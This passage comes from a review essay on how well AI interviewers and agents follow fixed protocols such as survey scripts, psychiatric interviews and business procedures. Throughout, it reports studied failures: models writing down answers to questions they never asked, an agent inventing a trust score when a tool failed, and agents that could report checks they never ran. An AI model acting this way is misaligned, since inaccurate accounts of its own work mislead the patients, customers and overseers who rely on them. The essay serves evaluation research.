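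*AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) gave an AI interviewer a harder script, a real survey by the American polling firm SSRS with 123 questions, branching, and random variation in the order of questions and answers. At the 1% error rate used earlier, an interviewer would have a 29% chance of getting through all 123 questions without altering any.

The developers say their system keeps strictly to the exact wording, but they report no error rate for this. They did find that it misinterpreted some answers. In the first round of calls, if a respondent said "liberal" when the options were "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the AI would choose "somewhat liberal" without asking. The developers changed the system to ask a follow-up question in such cases. Thirty people completed the second round, some of them answering a shorter version with 46 questions. A sample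 that size is large enough to find obvious faults but too small to show how often rare ones happen.

Gallup has tested AI interviewing on a much larger scale, with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages. Marlar and Leon describe the trials in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing* but give no results on fidelity. They point out that an old automated phone menu always treats the same input the same way, while an AI interviewer might not. Suppose a survey asks whether people felt happy most of the day yesterday, and two respondents say that work was difficult but the evening was better. Even if the AI reads the question correctly both times, it might record a "yes" for one respondent and ask the other a follow-up question.

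### Comparisons with human interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI and human interviewers, a field experiment in which AI voice agents interviewed job applicants. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, a firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or an AI. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group.

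Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. They were also more likely to start work and to stay, and those hired were no less productive. In the transcripts, the AI's interviews were more structured and consistent, and collected more information relevant to hiring. Formulas also have the advantage of being more consistent than experts.

The experiment shows that an AI can do better than people at collecting information for someone else to judge, which is a good reason to use one for hiring. Recruiters don't compare applicants' answers with published norms, so a chatbot could improve hiring by asking better questions than the human interviewers did. The same behaviour would spoil a PHQ-9 score, because that score is compared with published norms.

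A planned trial in Kenya would come closer to measuring fidelity. *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* describes a randomised comparison of AI and human callers, with 800 respondents and questions about vaccines. The researchers plan to measure the share of questions that each caller delivers. Outside reviewers, who won't know which transcripts came from the AI, will also rate how well the callers followed the protocol. The human callers provide a baseline, because people depart from scripts too. An AI that altered 2% of questions would be an improvement for a survey firm whose staff altered 10%, but not for one whose staff altered 1%.

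### Interviews that follow a topic guide

Many interviews follow a list of topics instead of a script, so fidelity in them means covering the topics and asking about them properly. Researchers have more often counted specific faults in these interviews than in scripted ones.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) coded all 428 turns that an AI interviewer took in 15 interviews. The bot asked two or more questions at once in 66 turns, which is 15% of all turns and 29% of the 230 that contained a question. This is a problem because people often answer only one of the questions, usually without saying which. The bot also asked few questions that explored an answer in more depth.

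*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared six interviews by clinicians with ten by a language model. The model began 77% of its questions in yes-or-no form, compared with 34% for the clinicians. It also tended to ask two things at once, typically by attaching an alternative to a yes-or-no question.

More seriously, both the clinicians and the model recorded answers in their notes on topics nobody had raised, and the model did this 2.5 times as often per session. They always recorded that the patient did not have the characteristic in question. The model's guesses were right 95% of the time.

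*Ungrounded answers* are correct final answers given without carrying out the steps that were meant to produce them. A model can easily achieve a high success rate this way when the characteristic it should ask about is rare. If 5% of patients have a history of seizures, a model that always writes "no seizures" is right 95% of the time, but it misses every patient the question is meant to find. The model would look reliable if its records were checked against the truth, and only a comparison with the interview transcripts would show that it never asked about seizures.

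In *Can AI interview?* (2026), two coders rated how specific and relevant the answers were in AI-led and human-led chat interviews. Good answers suggest that the interviewer did something right, but an interviewer who ignored the guide could also get them. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests AI interviewers in a simulated environment and uses language models to grade the transcripts. To check these graders, the researchers compared the topics that a model and human annotators found in each excerpt. On average, both found 69% of the topics that either did. The graders are therefore useful for comparing systems, but estimates of coverage based on them will contain a fair amount of error.

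Automated grading may be especially likely to miss departures from the protocol. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions between a voice agent and 80 participants in a study of older adults' care. A language model checked each session for the required parts and for drift away from them. In the sessions that people also checked, the model identified only 15 of the 30 turns they labelled as drift. If this is typical, the true amount of drift is about twice the automated count.

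### Diagnostic interviews

A structured psychiatric interview is harder to deliver than a questionnaire because the interviewer has to decide when an answer is complete and which follow-up questions it requires. Developers have responded by dividing the work among several modules.

*TRUST* (Tu, Powers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the CAPS-5, a standard clinical interview for post-traumatic stress disorder. The system has 241 prepared questions and 92 variables to assess, such as how strongly a patient avoids thinking about the trauma. A database stores the questions, marks which are compulsory, and records which variables depend on earlier results. On each turn, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first chooses what kind of remark to make, such as an acknowledgement, a clarifying question or a prepared question. If it chooses a prepared question, it picks one that the database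 makes available. After the patient replies, the model decides whether it has enough information to score the variable.

That last decision lets the model move on without asking the remaining questions if it thinks the patient has already covered a point. A skilled clinician does this too, but a model that makes that decision too early will skip questions while appearing to follow the procedure.

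The researchers tested TRUST by having it interview a model that played patients based on transcripts of real interviews. A linguist and a psychologist who specialises in the disorder compared five of these interviews with the originals, on a scale from −2 (much worse than the real clinician) to 2 (much better). The linguist's ratings averaged 0.03 and the psychologist's −0.14, which the researchers count as equivalent to the clinicians' performance.

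Five interviews are very few, and the ratings cover thoroughness, appropriateness and communication style, so an interviewer could be rated highly while rewording every question. Tu and colleagues counted how many of the prepared questions the real clinicians asked (46 to 83 per interview), but their table has no such count for TRUST. The psychologist also found that the system exaggerated what the patient said in four of the five interviews. If a patient politely agrees with an exaggerated summary, the exaggeration can affect the score.

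Two language models also rated the same interviews and gave TRUST average scores of 1.68 and 1.76, far above the human ratings. A developer who relied on the models' scores would have concluded that TRUST was much better than real clinicians.

In *MAGI* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four modules administer the MINI, a shorter interview that covers several psychiatric disorders. The first follows the interview's branching structure and keeps the conversation on each required point until the participant has addressed it. The second writes the questions, and the third determines whether the answer meets the criterion. If the answer is still unclear after five turns, the system offers the participant two options, at least one of which uses the MINI's exact phrasing. The fourth module makes the diagnosis and links it to what the participant said.

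MAGI keeps the branching fixed but deliberately rewords the questions. For loss of interest, a participant who has mentioned hobbies might be asked "Have your favorite activities felt less rewarding recently?" Another might be asked whether they still look forward to seeing friends. The first question is about pleasure in an activity and the second is about anticipation. A "yes" to the first suggests depression, while a "yes" to the second suggests its absence. A model can keep track of that reversal, but people who tend to agree with whatever they hear will look more depressed on the first question and less depressed on the second.

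Bi and colleagues evaluated the conversations and the diagnoses separately. Experts rated conversations with simulated participants on four five-point scales. MAGI scored 3.50 for completeness, compared with 3.37 for a single model that followed the MINI's decision tree. It led by 0.03 to 0.15 points on the other three scales. These gains are small for a system with four modules, and none of the scales measures wording.

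The diagnostic results are stronger. Four language models diagnosed participants from 1,002 interview transcripts, and the researchers measured agreement with experts' diagnoses using *kappa*, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Having the models work through the diagnostic criteria step by step raised kappa from 0.26–0.40 to 0.84–0.94 for suicide risk, and from 0.26–0.34 to 0.54–0.62 for depression. A fixed procedure can therefore help a model interpret an interview, but the study didn't test whether models conduct interviews properly, because every method worked from finished transcripts.

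### Wording checks and the age of the models

Among systems built around a fixed survey or diagnostic interview, only the end-to-end ones that Liu and colleagues tested have a published count of altered questions.

| Study | Model | Who answered | Check on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, end-to-end systems | Qwen-plus, DeepSeek-chat, GPT-4.1 | Simulated patients | Counted altered questions |
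| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 132 adults | None reported |
| Lang and Eskenazi | Undisclosed | 145 people who completed the survey | None reported |
| Leybzon and colleagues | Undisclosed | 30 people who completed the second survey | Exact wording by design, no error rate |
| Tu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simulated patients | None reported |
| Bi and colleagues | Several | Simulated participants in the conversation test | Rewords on purpose |

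The only count of alterations comes from conversations between language models. Real patients interrupt, cry, misunderstand and ask what a question means, and a model has most reason to leave the script when they do. The simulated patient who gave vague answers led to more alterations than the others did, so the count may understate how often models would make them with real patients.

However, the models in these studies are old. Tu and colleagues used a version of Claude from October 2024, the HopeBot sessions took place in March and April 2025, and GPT-4.1 came out that April. The models of late 2026 are much better at long tasks. They probably lose their place in a 53-question form far less often, and it would be surprising if they still repeated questions in almost every conversation. The error counts that Liu and colleagues report are therefore probably too high for current models.

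As models become more capable, they may reword questions just as often even if they repeat fewer of them. Models repeat questions because they lose track of the conversation, and greater capability should help with that. But a model that rewords a question for a vague or upset patient may know what the form says and think that another wording would be kinder or clearer. A more capable model could do this just as often, only more skilfully. Researchers could test this by giving current models the same forms, including patients who are distressed or confused, and comparing each question with the printed text.

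## When does adapting the questions measure better?

With a fixed script, everyone hears the same words, but people can still understand them differently. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) describes a respondent who said that five people lived in the home, then mentioned a sister who was away at college. The interviewer, who had to keep to the script, could only ask how many the respondent would say lived there, and recorded five. A second interviewer, who was free to explain, said that the survey didn't count people who were away at school, and the answer became four.

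A survey can standardise the words of a question or its meaning. *Conversational interviewing* tries to standardise the meaning. The interviewer reads the question as written, then says whatever is needed to make sure the respondent understands it as its designers intended.

### Interviewers who can explain a question

Schober and Conrad compared the two approaches in a laboratory experiment, published in full in 1997. Conrad and Schober describe the design in *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*. Twenty-two professional interviewers asked 12 questions from US government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. The respondents answered on behalf of fictional people, using floor plans, receipts and short descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers. The interviewers couldn't see this material.

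All the interviewers studied the surveys' official definitions for an hour. Half then learned to keep strictly to the script, while the other half learned to explain questions in their own words, even if the respondent didn't ask for help.

Half of the fictional situations fitted the questions clearly and half fitted badly. For a question about half bathrooms, for example, some respondents had a floor plan showing a room with a toilet and a sink. Others had a plan where the room had only one fixture, so it wasn't a half bathroom under the official definition, which requires two.

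| | Strict script | Free to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, situation fits clearly | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, situation fits badly | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

The overall benefit depends on how often people's situations fit the questions badly. If half of them do, as in the experiment, these figures imply that about 63% of answers will be correct with the script and 93% with explanations. If only 5% do, about 94% and 97% will be correct, a difference that may not justify an interview three times as long.

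Conrad reports in *Conversational Interviewing* that explanations helped both when respondents asked for them and when interviewers volunteered them. Volunteered explanations matter because people who misunderstand a question often don't realise it.

In *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker tested three compromises between a strict script and free explanation, using 33 more interviewers. One group read out the official definitions on request, another explained them in their own words on request, and the third read them out whenever a respondent seemed to need help. When a respondent's situation fitted the question badly, all three groups got more accurate answers than the strict script but less accurate ones than free explanation. Their interviews took between seven and eight minutes.

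The researchers concluded that the timing of interviewers' help may matter more than its wording. Their results only partly support this. Among interviewers who could step in uninvited, those who used their own words got more accurate answers than those who read out definitions. But they also spent longer on each interview, and their results came from the earlier experiment, so the wording may not explain the difference. A chatbot with a set of prepared definitions would probably get part of the benefit without composing anything.

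### Results from real surveys

In real surveys, researchers usually can't check whether an answer is correct. In their 2000 study, Conrad and Schober had 227 Americans answer the same ten factual questions in two telephone interviews about a week apart. The first interview was scripted. The second was scripted for about half the respondents and conversational for the rest. People changed 21.8% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11.0% when it was scripted.

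To check whether the changed answers were more accurate, the interviewers also asked people to list the purchases they had counted for each "yes". In the conversational interviews, 95% of these purchases fitted the official definitions, compared with 57% in the scripted ones. Some respondents had counted phone bills as purchases of telephones or accessories, and many had counted the petrol used when moving house as a moving expense. The conversational interviews took a median of nine minutes, compared with five for the scripted ones.

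Many of the explanations were unnecessary. In the transcribed conversational interviews, respondents gave the same answer as before after 76% of the interviewers' interventions. *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing* (Mittereder, Durow and colleagues, 2018) also found that interviewers seemed to explain questions when there was no sign of confusion. Under Heiner's condition, these are wrong departures, but each takes only a little time. An interviewer can make many of them and still do better than the script, as long as the explanations are accurate. About 95% of the definitions in the transcribed interviews were accurate.

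It is less clear that explanations improve answers about opinions. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, asked 490 people ten questions twice in one telephone call. People changed 9.0% of their factual answers with explanations and 6.8% without them. For opinions, the figures were 27.8% and 19.7%. Hubbard and colleagues attribute the extra changes to better understanding in both cases, but had no independent check on the new answers.

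For opinions, most of the effect came from explaining the answer options. People changed 40% of these answers when interviewers could define the options, and 23% under the script. Defining terms in the question itself made no significant difference. One definition said that "extremely risky" meant that driving while drowsy would cause an accident every time. Anyone who accepted this would have had to give a lower rating, even if they still thought drowsy driving was just as dangerous. The pattern remained when the researchers left that question out, but a definition can change an opinion rating without making it more accurate.

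Conversational interviewing could also make results depend more on who asks the questions. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Answers improved, and differences between interviewers did not increase substantially or often. This is reassuring about interviewers who use an agreed technique, but it is weaker evidence about a survey in which some interviewers privately decide to explain a word and others don't.

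Sometimes rewording the scripted question can prevent misunderstandings as well as adapting it can. Conrad and Schober found 139 misunderstandings of their question about moving expenses, and 130 of them concerned two points. Adding a few words to the question could have prevented most of these. For household furniture, people misunderstood 23 of the definition's 26 parts, and a question that covered them all would be unreadable. The case for adapting is stronger when misunderstandings are too varied for rewording to fix.

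### Chatbots that ask for more detail

Open questions, which people answer in their own words, give an interviewer more to do. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 1,800 Americans in July 2024. They asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and occupation. In one group, a chatbot asked people to elaborate on their answers or make them more relevant. In another, it sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. A control group had no follow-up questions.

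In the two opinion questions that the researchers could compare, asking for more detail raised both the share of specific answers and the share that gave reasons by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points on average. The answers were no more relevant or complete than those in the control group.

The result is stronger evidence for asking a second question than for the chatbot's judgment. The chatbot followed up on at least 96% of the answers to every question, almost as if it were following a fixed rule. A scripted "Can you tell me more about that?" might have produced much of the same improvement, but no group received one.

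Asking people to confirm a category was a poor check on the chatbot's interpretation. Respondents agreed with the category the chatbot assigned 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the question, but human coders who later read a sample of the answers agreed only 61% to 91% of the time. Respondents chose "none of the above" in under 5% of cases, while the coders used it in 10% to 40%. Barari and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to say yes. A chatbot that turns "sometimes" into "several days" and asks "Is that right?" may get a yes from patients who would have marked something else on the form.

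Requests for elaboration increased dropout at the first question by two to three percentage points and lengthened the survey from about three minutes to about six. People who stayed rated the experience only slightly worse. In an earlier experiment with 1,200 people (Barari, Slowinski and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*), follow-up questions did not improve the answers of people using mobile devices. The chatbot in the 2026 article ran on a descendant of GPT-3, so current models would probably ask better questions and sort answers more accurately, but it's less likely that people have become more willing to contradict a chatbot.

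Models also differ in how often they choose to ask a follow-up. In *The AI interviewer*, Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues (2026) replayed ten human interviews to six models. The interviews had 54 main questions, on subjects such as family, work and health, and the original interviewer had asked no follow-ups. Each model received the same answers and decided whether to ask a follow-up. Among the five models that completed all ten interviews, the average number of follow-ups per interview ranged from 19 for GPT-5 Chat to 46 for Grok 4.

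Three experts in psycholinguistics judged the models' decisions about whether to ask a follow-up. When a model moved on without one, the experts agreed 85% to 93% of the time. They judged Grok 4's follow-ups necessary least often and GPT-5 Chat's most often. In one interview, Grok 4 mentioned the respondent's high neuroticism score 24 times.

Another model, GPT-4o, answered the follow-up questions in place of the original respondents, so the study can't show whether asking more questions would get better information from people. It does show that a research team could more than double the amount of probing by changing the interviewing model. Interviews from before and after the change would then be hard to compare.

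### Adaptive tests with fixed rules

*Computerised adaptive testing* gives different people different questions without leaving the choice to anyone's judgment. Software picks each question from a bank of questions whose statistical properties researchers have already estimated from many people's answers.

In the *two-parameter model*, a standard model for items with two possible answers, the chance that someone answers "yes" is

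*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's level of the trait, such as depression, with 0 as the average. The item's *difficulty*, *b*, is the level at which half of people say yes. Its *discrimination*, *a*, measures how sharply the chance of a yes rises around that level. The *information* that the item provides about someone at level *θ* is

*a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

An item provides the most information when *P* is one half, because the software learns little from an answer it could already predict. Items with a higher *a* provide more information at that point because they separate people more sharply.

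Take an invented bank of four yes/no items. The software starts by assuming that the patient is average, and calculates how much information each item would provide:

| Item | *a* | *b* | Information at the start | After "yes" to "I felt sad" | After "no" to "I felt sad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt a little down" | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| "I felt sad" | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | Already asked | Already asked |
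| "I felt hopeless" | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| "I slept badly" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The software starts by assuming that trait levels follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It presents "I felt sad" first because that statement provides the most information. If the patient says yes, the software combines the answer with the starting assumption, and the most likely level becomes 0.52. "I felt hopeless" provides the most information at that level, so it comes next. If the patient says no, the estimate becomes −0.52 and the next statement is "I felt a little down" instead.

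The software repeats these steps until the estimate is precise enough. Its *standard error*, the typical size of the remaining uncertainty, is approximately

1 ÷ √(1 + total information from the items)

The 1 inside the square root comes from the starting assumption. To reach a standard error of 0.3, the items must provide about 10.1 units of information in total. No item in this bank can provide more than 1 unit, so a real test with similar items would need at least 11. Items with several answer options usually provide more information, so the test can be shorter.

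As with the PROMIS item banks, two patients who answer only the first item in common still get scores on the same scale. The test is also fully a protocol, because its designers have fixed the wording, the starting point, and the rules for choosing the next item and for stopping. The same answers therefore always lead to the same questions and the same score.

A language model could read the items aloud, but it would have to keep their exact wording. If it softened "I felt hopeless" to "I felt a bit discouraged", patients with milder depression would also say yes. The software would still use the original item's difficulty of 1, so it would overestimate their depression and choose the next item from the wrong part of the bank.

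The method also has limits. This version assumes that the items measure a single trait and that, among people with the same level of that trait, one answer doesn't affect another. Because the method selects items for what they add to the score, a patient with mild symptoms might never see a question about self-harm. A clinic that wants everyone to answer that question has to make it compulsory.

### Diagnostic interviews without a fixed rule

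A model that conducts an open diagnostic interview goes through similar steps, but uses its own judgment at each one. It forms a view of what might be wrong, chooses a question, updates its view and decides when to stop. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models do this.

The researchers created 345 simulated patients with 23 psychiatric disorders. Each patient began with one complaint and revealed another symptom only if the model asked about it. On every turn, the model listed the disorders it was considering, then asked a question or gave a diagnosis. It could ask for up to 20 turns. The researchers ran the test twice, with a different model playing the patients and judging the interviews each time. These are the results with GPT 5.6 Terra in that role:

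| Model | Average turns | Required evidence collected | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.4 | 69% | 76% |
| GPT 5.4 | 15.1 | 73% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 67% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.5 | 58% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 63% | 41% |

"Required evidence" means the symptoms and other criteria that a model needed to check for the diagnosis it gave. On average, every model collected less than three-quarters of it. A structured interview requires the interviewer to go through the criteria, while these models could stop as soon as they were confident.

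Most of the models also dropped possible diagnoses too early. Claude Sonnet 5's lists included, on average, only 59% of the disorders that the patient's answers had not yet ruled out. It still gave more correct diagnoses than any other model, so some of the disorders it dropped may have been possible but unlikely. Shin and colleagues' measure of list quality correlated only moderately (0.43) with psychiatrists' ratings, which is another reason not to treat every omission as a mistake.

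The researchers describe Qwen3 as committing to a diagnosis early. Claude and Gemini both ended their interviews sooner, but Qwen3 collected the least evidence and considered poorer sets of diagnoses along the way. In 19% of Qwen3's interviews and 30% of Llama 3.3's, the model collected enough evidence to support its diagnosis but was still wrong. This can happen when a model asks mainly about the symptoms of the disorder it already has in mind, when another disorder would explain them better. An adaptive test can also start with a poor estimate, but its rule keeps selecting questions whose answers are hard to predict.

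None of the models in *DIPSY* followed a structured interview for comparison, so the results don't show that a fixed procedure would have produced more correct diagnoses. The patients were also simulated, and the two weakest models were already old. Even so, the three newer models had similar accuracy but averaged between 7 and 15 turns, so their thresholds for ending the interview seem to have differed.

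### Choosing where to adapt

Adapting the questions makes the most sense when nobody will compare the answer with a published number. A researcher who wants to learn why patients stop taking a medicine doesn't know in advance which questions matter, and a follow-up put to only one patient may reveal something the script's author hadn't thought of. A doctor's open question about what has changed since the last visit may do the same. In these cases, missing a detail is a bigger risk than asking two people slightly different questions.

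Explaining a question that people misunderstand is also worthwhile when the question has an agreed meaning and a factual answer. The survey agency can say what counts as a bedroom, and people who understand the definition will count more accurately. But the PHQ-9's cut-off already reflects people's misreadings, so a chatbot that explains an item, as HopeBot's users sometimes asked it to, needs evidence of how the explanation affects scores.

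When scores must be comparable, designers can still allow adaptation by testing in advance the rule that governs it, as they do for adaptive tests. They could also test in advance a set of prepared explanations and a rule for when to offer them.

A clinic can often use both fixed and adaptive questions if it keeps them separate. The chatbot can deliver all nine PHQ-9 items as printed and record the answers before it asks anything else. It can then ask the patient about a divorce, bad nights or an answer that seemed odd, and pass those replies to the doctor without changing the score. The order matters because a sympathetic conversation halfway through the questionnaire could affect the remaining answers.

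## Is it enough to instruct the model, or must software enforce the protocol?

A clinic can put the PHQ-9 in a chatbot's prompt and tell the model to follow it, or it can have ordinary software run the form and give the model only part of the work. Researchers have compared these approaches mostly on companies' *standard operating procedures* (SOPs), the written steps for recurring tasks such as refunding a customer. In these experiments the model is an *agent*, which means it can call *tools*, functions that look something up or change a record. Every call is logged, so researchers can check which steps the agent carried out without relying on its own account.

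### How a benchmark task runs

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,811 tasks based on ten procedures, from aircraft inspection to patient intake. One procedure, "know your business", sets out how to vet a company before dealing with it. The agent has to check that the company's details are complete, verify its registration, licences and tax identity, and find out who owns it and whether any owner is under sanctions. It then approves the company or escalates the case to a person.

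The test program gives the agent the written procedure, descriptions of eight tools and the details of an invented food importer. The agent uses separate tools to confirm that the registration is active and that the licence and tax number are valid. The next tool names two owners, and the last finds one of them on a sanctions list. The agent answers "escalate", and the program compares this with a stored answer. The tools return results that the researchers prepared in advance instead of consulting real registers, so every agent sees the same facts.

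An agent gets the same mark if it answers "escalate" without calling any tool because it thinks the importer looks suspicious. Its answer is ungrounded, like the "no seizures" that a psychiatric intake model wrote down without asking. The same guess could be wrong about the next company, which may look just as suspicious but have owners with nothing against them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 27% of the tasks right when it only called tools and 48% when it also wrote out its reasoning between calls. On the "know your business" tasks, it got 19% and 36%, respectively. In a content moderation procedure, the tool that calculates a user's trust score sometimes failed, and the agent made up a score between 0 and 100.

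Newer models do better, but the improvement hasn't been steady. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) cites later SOP-Bench results of 72% for Claude 4 Opus and 63% for the more recent Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the first ones because the benchmark has changed. A language model drafted the original procedures, while human experts wrote those in the version that Nandi and colleagues (2026) presented at the KDD conference.

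### Correct outcomes from faulty processes

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with outcome and process as separate scores. Its 120 tasks come from six regulated areas of customer service, including banking, insurance and government benefits. In one task, a customer tells a bank that a cash machine paid out $60 but took $100 from the account. Under Regulation E, an American banking rule, a bank that requires written confirmation of the error must tell the customer so, and say where to send it, when the customer first reports the error. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one of them tells the customer about the written confirmation.

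| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

Across 840 runs, the agents reached the right outcome 69% of the time, but they did so by a compliant process only 14% of the time. A company that checked only outcomes would see no difference between GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

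A run failed if it missed a single requirement, however minor. A language model judged the requirements about what the agent said, and 329 of the 466 runs with a right outcome but a faulty process failed on its verdict alone. An expert who reviewed 120 transcripts agreed with 95% of the failures that the marking found, but the team had used the same transcripts to refine the judge. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but marking errors would have to be very large to account for the 55-point gap. The table also doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

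Models also seem to follow instructions less reliably under pressure. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes tests in which agents faced claims of authority, urgency, appeals to empathy or obscure wording. Even when agents still completed their tasks, they often followed the rules much less. An upset patient puts similar pressure on a chatbot without meaning to.

### One step at a time

Schabert and Peters tested whether agents follow a procedure better when they can't see all of it. They ran 15,475 trials on 13 SOP-Bench procedures with four open-weight models. Schabert works at Amazon Web Services, the models ran on its Bedrock service, and Amazon researchers built SOP-Bench.

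They first rewrote each procedure to name the exact tool for every step, give thresholds for decisions, cover special cases and mark the compulsory steps. They then tested the same text in two conditions. In one, the agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released one step at a time, each after the agent reported finishing the previous one.

They counted an agent as following the procedure if it called at least half of the tools expected for the task. A correct answer from an agent that fell short of this was ungrounded. The main results cover 12 of the procedures:

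| | Ministral 3 8B (small) | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the procedure** | | | | |
| Whole procedure in prompt | 76% | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| One step at a time | 95% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| **Ungrounded answers, share of trials** | | | | |
| Whole procedure in prompt | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| One step at a time | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Correct and followed the procedure** | | | | |
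| Whole procedure in prompt | 61.0% | 78.6% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| One step at a time | 67.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| **Change in all correct answers** | +2.3 points | −2.5 points | −4.7 points | −3.8 points |

Step-by-step delivery almost eliminated ungrounded answers. The small model gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy, mostly because it backed answers with the procedure where it had previously taken shortcuts. Its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers overall, because they could no longer take shortcuts and didn't make up for the loss.

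The problem was much bigger in "know your business" than in the overall rates. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of correct answers there, depending on the model, came without the prescribed checks. Schabert and Peters say that these agents ran none of the checks, although their measure would also count an agent that ran a few. When the procedure was delivered step by step, the share fell to 8% for the small model and zero for the others.

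DeepSeek's results in this domain suggest another problem. With the procedure in its prompt, it got 73 of 90 companies right, including 36 for which it hadn't run the checks. Once it had to run them, it got only 35 right. A shortcut shouldn't beat the procedure by that much unless the answer key doesn't match the procedure. In the benchmark's public release, 34 tasks in this domain have the answer "awaiting information", although the written rules would send most of them to a person. An agent would match the key on those tasks if it stopped when it noticed a gap in the company's details, but not if it carried on and escalated. Schabert and Peters corrected several procedures before their main trials, so this may not be the explanation. If it is, some of the "ungrounded" answers were sensible early stops.

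The improvement in following the procedure also depends on what share of the expected tools an agent must call to count as following it. The improvement holds for any threshold from 30% to 70%. But if an agent has to call every expected tool, the result reverses for two of the models. GLM 5 drops from 87% with the whole procedure to 84% with single steps, and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. Schabert and Peters argue that the benchmark can't show which measure is right, because it doesn't list the tools each task needs. When they inferred the list from correct runs in one condition, the other condition looked worse. They conclude that the fall in ungrounded answers is robust for the small model but depends on the measure for the larger ones.

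None of these measures covers the order of the calls or whether the agent used what a tool returned. The server also moved on when the agent reported finishing a step, so an agent could still have reported a check it never ran.

Rewriting the procedure may matter more than changing how the agent receives it. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek's grounded accuracy was 61% with the original text in the prompt and 78% with the rewritten text. Releasing the rewritten text step by step left accuracy at 78%. Adding words like "must" did little alone, because the agent needed the exact tools, thresholds and special cases. But clearer rules also made the answer easier to guess, and the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. A company that can make only one change should probably rewrite its procedure, then check whether its agent still runs the steps.

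### Procedures that branch

An agent that sees one step at a time can't look ahead. Averaged over the four models, step-by-step delivery lowered grounded accuracy on two procedures that involve decision trees, by 22 points for video moderation and 14 for detecting referral abuse. The biggest gain was 40 points, on a procedure for detecting fake web traffic. Agents had mostly ignored that procedure when it was in the prompt.

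In one customer service procedure, the step that decided whether a case was resolved or needed escalation listed the conditions for escalation first. An agent working step by step tended to stop at the first match and escalate, while an agent reading the whole text could see that "resolved" was also possible. In pilot runs, the step-by-step version did 14 points worse than giving the agent the whole procedure in a prompt. After an automated editor put "resolved" first, the gap shrank to 4 points.

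A controller can also choose the branch itself. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues tested this in *Beyond IVR* (2026) on 703 simulated conversations about online orders, loans and telephone services. They turned each procedure into a graph of tasks. After each tool call, ordinary code read the result, applied a condition such as "the risk level is acceptable", and gave the agent only the instructions and tools for the next task. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed a tool call, added one or changed the order. Otherwise, the score was the share of details, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly.

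GPT-4o averaged 0.56 with the whole procedure in its prompt and 0.72 with the controller. Nearly all of that difference came from conversations in which something went wrong:

| GPT-4o's score when | Whole procedure in prompt | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Without the controller, agents often carried on after a failure as though they had the missing result. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better with the controller (0.65) than GPT-4o did without it.

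These models date from 2024, and the researchers work for Observe.AI, which uses a similar controller for more than 6,000 customer calls a day. Still, the pattern may help explain why Schabert and Peters saw no gain in accuracy for capable models. Their tools returned prepared results and, unlike real ones, didn't time out or break down. A company that tests only cases in which the tools work could wrongly conclude that it doesn't need a controller.

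### Checking the agent as it works

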